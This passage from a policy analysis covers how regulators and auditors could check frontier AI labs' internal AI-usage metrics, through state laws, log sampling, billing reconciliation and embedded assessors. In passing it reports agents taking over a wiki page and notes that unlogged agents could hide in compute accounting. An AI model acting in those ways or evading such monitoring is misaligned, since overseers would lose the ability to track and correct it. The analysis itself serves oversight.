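The table sorts the indicators by how widely a lab could share them, largely following the sensitivity ratings from Chan and colleagues.

| Audience | Indicators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Researcher uplift from large surveys, AI-led share, production success rates, rate of capability progress for released models | They describe the lab's overall position but reveal little about its methods |
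| The public, as an industry total | Capital share of research spending, compute for internal AI use, agent hours | The trend is useful, but one lab's figures could reveal its strategy |
| A regulator alone | Experiment counts, compute and staffing by project, AI use in high-stakes decisions, detailed permission lists, subversion incidents, forecasts for unreleased models | They could reveal research plans or security weaknesses |

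The right audience also depends on how detailed and how old the data are. A lab might publish its total research headcount now, release the breakdown by team a year later, and never publish the staffing of individual projects. The regulator would need each lab's figures as well as the industry total. It could then announce that at least one lab had crossed a threshold without naming it.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results voluntarily, but companies may leave out weak ones. A lab should therefore choose the audience for each indicator before it sees the results, so that it cannot reclassify a figure as a trade secret once the figure nears a threshold.

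## How a regulator could check the data

A regulator who receives a lab's usage figures has to check whether they are accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that labs would collect most of these figures themselves, and that a lab that fears government intervention might understate how much of its research it has automated. To check a figure, an outsider has to see the records behind it and be able to tell whether any are missing. Current laws give authorities little help in getting the records or finding gaps in them.

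### What labs must report now

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for large frontier developers. None of them requires a lab to report its researcher uplift, its AI-led share or any other usage metric. Each requires the lab to provide a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The EU's rules centre on reports about individual models.

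| Law | What authorities receive | How often | Usage metrics required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the lab sets | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, sent to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | None, but the office may add reporting rules |
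| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, sent to the state's emergency management agency, plus a redacted audit report | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule; audits yearly from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A report on each model with systemic risk, sent to the EU's AI Office | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | None for internal research |

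SB 53 as enacted exempts the summaries from public records requests (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped an earlier draft's plan for annual independent audits starting in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

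New York's office has more control. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) lets the office refuse a lab's preferred schedule and consider further reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking authority broad. New York could therefore probably require usage metrics by regulation, without passing another law.

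Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Under the law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work.

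The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, and assesses the lab's internal controls. The audit covers a usage figure only if the framework relies on it. Suppose a lab's framework commits it to measuring the AI-led share every month and adding human reviewers when that share reaches 25%. The auditor would have to check whether the lab did so. If the rule were only an unpublished internal practice, the auditor could ignore it.

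Illinois officials may learn less than the auditor. The lab only has to send them a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version.

A summary can also leave out the key number. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, omitted the private version's central estimate of the acceleration. If a quarterly summary had used the public wording, California would have learned nothing new from it.

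The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It mentions user access and inference compute as possible points for extra evaluations, so a lab could write a usage trigger into its EU framework, but it doesn't have to. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These powers cover models on the EU market, and the Act's preamble largely excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes. An unreleased research model might therefore not be covered.

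Labs can reuse one document in several jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's framework under California law and as its public summary under the EU code, so a usage trigger added to it would reach both authorities.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory tracking

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June blueprint for a federal law, would go further than any of these rules. It would require labs to publish how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and to share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the measurements, using methods CAISI developed.

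OpenAI published its agent hours and success rates in September and repeated that it and other companies should be required to track this progress publicly. The company has an interest in the form such a law takes. Its blueprint would override state laws on the same risks and let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a release.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint presents its requirements as a list, although some depend on others being in place first. For example, assessors can't check measurements of self-improvement until CAISI has decided how to take them, and OpenAI itself writes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this progress. CAISI would also need staff who can read a lab's logs.

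In the meantime, voluntary disclosure leaves gaps. Fortune (2026) reports that days before OpenAI published its September figures, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Their definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

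### An audit from definitions to billing records

An auditor would start with the definition of a usage metric, because they can't recalculate a number without knowing what it counts. If an agent is open for ten hours but spends four of them waiting for a person to reply, the lab could count either ten agent hours or six. It can also be unclear whether a metric includes subagents. eWeek includes them in OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, but OpenAI's own account mentions them only when it describes how many agents run at once. The auditor and the lab should settle such questions in writing before the auditor sees any results.

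The auditor then obtains the raw logs, with each session's start and end times, user account, model and token count. The lab could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one entry is edited. Checking the logs against this hash would reveal any edits made after that day, but not whether the original logs were complete.

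Missing records are the main worry when a lab wants to stay below a trigger. An auditor can't find missing sessions by sampling from the lab's own list, so the auditor also has to sample sessions from the servers and look for each one in the list. If the lab has left out 5% of its sessions, a random sample of 60 from the servers has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling from the list and checking each entry against the servers catches entries that the lab invented or described wrongly.

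Metrics such as the production success rate also depend on judgement, so the auditor has people judge a sample of tasks again. These people should not know the lab's verdicts. Suppose the lab must act at a success rate of 75%, and it marked 142 of the 200 sampled tasks (71%) as successes. The new judges change 16 failures to successes and 6 successes to failures, which raises the total to 152, or 76%.

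With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the auditor can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 75%. The disagreements are more informative. If the lab were equally likely to err in either direction, 22 disagreements would split 16 to 6 or more unevenly only about 5% of the time. The auditor would therefore have reason to suspect that the lab marks its agents too harshly, and to judge a larger sample.

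The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes, as Wilson Sonsini confirms. But the Act also lets the lab make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. An auditor needs to write down 200 verdicts to do this comparison, so the lab would at least have to let the auditor keep a coded sheet of results without the contents of the tasks.

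The last step is to reconcile the metric with records that the lab keeps for other reasons. Inference bills and server logs can confirm how much agents ran, code repositories can confirm how much code the lab merged, and payroll can confirm how many researchers it employs. Compute allocation records can show how much of the lab's hardware went to research. Chan and colleagues expect labs to track compute meticulously already, because labs have to control costs and reserve hardware months before a large training run.

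These records are most useful when the lab's incentive in keeping them is the opposite of its incentive in safety reporting. The US research tax credit, for example, covers researchers' wages and some rented computing, so a lab gains by classifying as much work as it can as research. If its tax return lists 1,000 researchers but its safety metric covers only 600, the auditor can ask what the other 400 do. Records held by someone else, such as a cloud provider's invoices, are better still because the lab can't edit them.

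### A worked reconciliation

In this illustrative example, a lab has 1,000 researchers who work eight hours a day, and it reports the same ratio that OpenAI did, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Its servers should therefore show

1,000 × 8 × 3.1 = 24,800 agent-hours a day

which is equivalent to about 1,033 agents running day and night. Suppose that the server logs show 31,000 agent-hours instead. The auditor has to account for the other 6,200.

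| Source of the difference | Agent-hours a day | Should the lab have counted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents missing from the lab's count | 3,000 | Yes |
| New tools that the lab did not yet track | 1,700 | Yes |
| Other departments' agents charged to research accounts | 900 | No |
| Unexplained | 600 | Unknown |

The lab may have left the tools untracked in good faith. OpenAI notes that its own metrics cover "most, but not all" agent use because its tools change so quickly. Adding the subagents and the new tools brings the total to 29,500 agent-hours, or 3.69 agent-workdays per human workday. The 600 unexplained hours could raise the ratio to 3.76 at most. The auditor can therefore report that the lab crossed a trigger of 3.5 without explaining those hours, but would have to keep investigating if the trigger were 3.75, because the hours could put the lab over it.

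Checking payroll records can change the ratio even more. Suppose they show that 300 of the 1,000 "researchers" are managers and support staff, whose agents account for 2,000 of the 29,500 hours. If the trigger is meant to cover only people who do research, the ratio is 27,500 ÷ (700 × 8), or 4.9. OpenAI's published ratio uses the broader definition of a researcher.

The auditor can also check the logs against the bills. If agents cost an average of $80 an hour to run, 31,000 hours a day should cost about $2.5 million. A daily bill of $4 million would mean the agents had used more expensive models than the auditor assumed, or that some of their hours were also missing from the logs.

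### Assessors inside the labs

Outsiders already have some of the access that such an audit would need. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

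OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A long delay could make a usage trigger go off too late.

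METR's October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report shows what redactions can hide. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

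METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official with only the redacted report would have formed too favourable a view, and under the Illinois law officials may have only redacted reports. They could reduce this problem, without exposing trade secrets, by asking the auditor to state in the version they receive whether the redacted material made the auditor more or less confident in the lab's conclusion.

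### Where securities law helps

Securities law provides another check on labs that sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to ask for the records behind a claim such as Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code output.

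Liability under securities law covers only what matters to a reasonable investor, and investors rarely lose money because a lab understated how much AI helps its researchers. Securities law therefore does more to deter a lab from exaggerating its speedup than from understating it to avoid a safety trigger. A court may also find nothing false in a claim that is true but uninformative, such as that a lab merged 45 times as much code per engineer, if the figure is correct under some definition of "engineer".

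Opinions get more protection than statements of fact. In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. Whether a lab has met an acceleration threshold is largely a matter of judgement, so an investor would probably have to show that the company did not believe its own assessment or hid how weak its basis was.

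Damages are limited too. Under Section 11, buyers can recover roughly the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. If they paid $100 and the shares now trade at $130, they can recover nothing, however false the claim was. For later reports to investors, the main anti-fraud rule requires proof of intent or recklessness and doesn't cover pure silence. A lab with no public investors doesn't file such reports.

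The state AI laws partly fill this gap. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover a lab that understated its speedup to make its models look safer. But they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and the penalties are small relative to the largest labs' revenue. The maximum is $1 million in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, which is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in every five minutes at their August revenue run rate.

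### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. At the largest US banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, work on site throughout the year. They see internal records, question staff, and learn how the bank operates day to day. METR's staff can do much the same at Anthropic, but their legal position is quite different.

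| Arrangement | Basis for access | Who sees the findings | Power to order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the lab | The public, after narrow redactions | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with the lab, each with its own scope | The public, after redactions and possible delays | None |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | State law | The lab in full; the state and the public with redactions | None |
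| Bank examiners | Federal law | The bank and its regulators, normally in confidence | Their agency can order changes and impose penalties |

A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings, and obstructing one is a crime, but a lab that only has an agreement with its assessors can decline to renew it. Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish, so other experts can challenge its reasoning and the public learns of a problem even if no official acts. A regulator could both give assessors a legal right of access and require a public summary of their findings.

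Even supervisors with close access can act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not made the bank fix the problems quickly enough. A usage trigger avoids some of this delay if the rule already sets out what the lab must do once an assessor confirms the figure.

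Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. For a year after senior bank examiners leave government, US law bars them from working for a bank they examined. Labs and evaluators recruit from the same small group of researchers, so embedded assessors may need a similar rule.

### What would stay hard to check

A regulator can't tell from logs, however complete and accurate, how much research a lab would have done without AI. An auditor can confirm 24,800 agent-hours and still not know whether they doubled the lab's progress or hardly affected it. As METR (2026) notes, working out how much progress is due to AI also requires estimates of what people and training compute contributed. Even a randomised staged release would measure only the gain over the previous model.

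A lab could also run a system that doesn't appear in any of the logs it hands over. An auditor can look for one by comparing the chips the lab has bought or rented, and the electricity they use, with the work in its records. This could expose a secret training run that occupied tens of thousands of chips. Unlogged agents would be much harder to find. If one chip can serve five agents, the 1,033 agents in the example above need only about 207 chips, or 0.2% of a fleet of 100,000. Ordinary accounting errors could easily hide that many.

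Employees might be the only people who could reveal such a system. California protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of its law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, while New York's law has no whistleblower protections. That gap is significant because New York's regulator has the most freedom to ask for new data.

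US regulators mostly can't check data from foreign labs. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A lab in China that serves no one in New York has no duty to report, and even if it did, a US auditor would have no right to inspect its servers. OpenAI's blueprint suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could develop shared ways to measure progress and check agreed safeguards, but each government would have to consent to the checks. Models that anyone can download are also hard to monitor, because the developer has no logs of what other people do with them.

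The choice of auditor may be easier to fix. Illinois bars auditors and labs from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars labs from making payment depend on the result. But the lab still hires the auditor, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they inspected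 reduced their pollution.

New York could pay for something similar without much change, since its law already charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office. But random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and there are few for frontier AI. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, already has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so a regulator who wanted an auditor with no ties to either company would have to exclude it.
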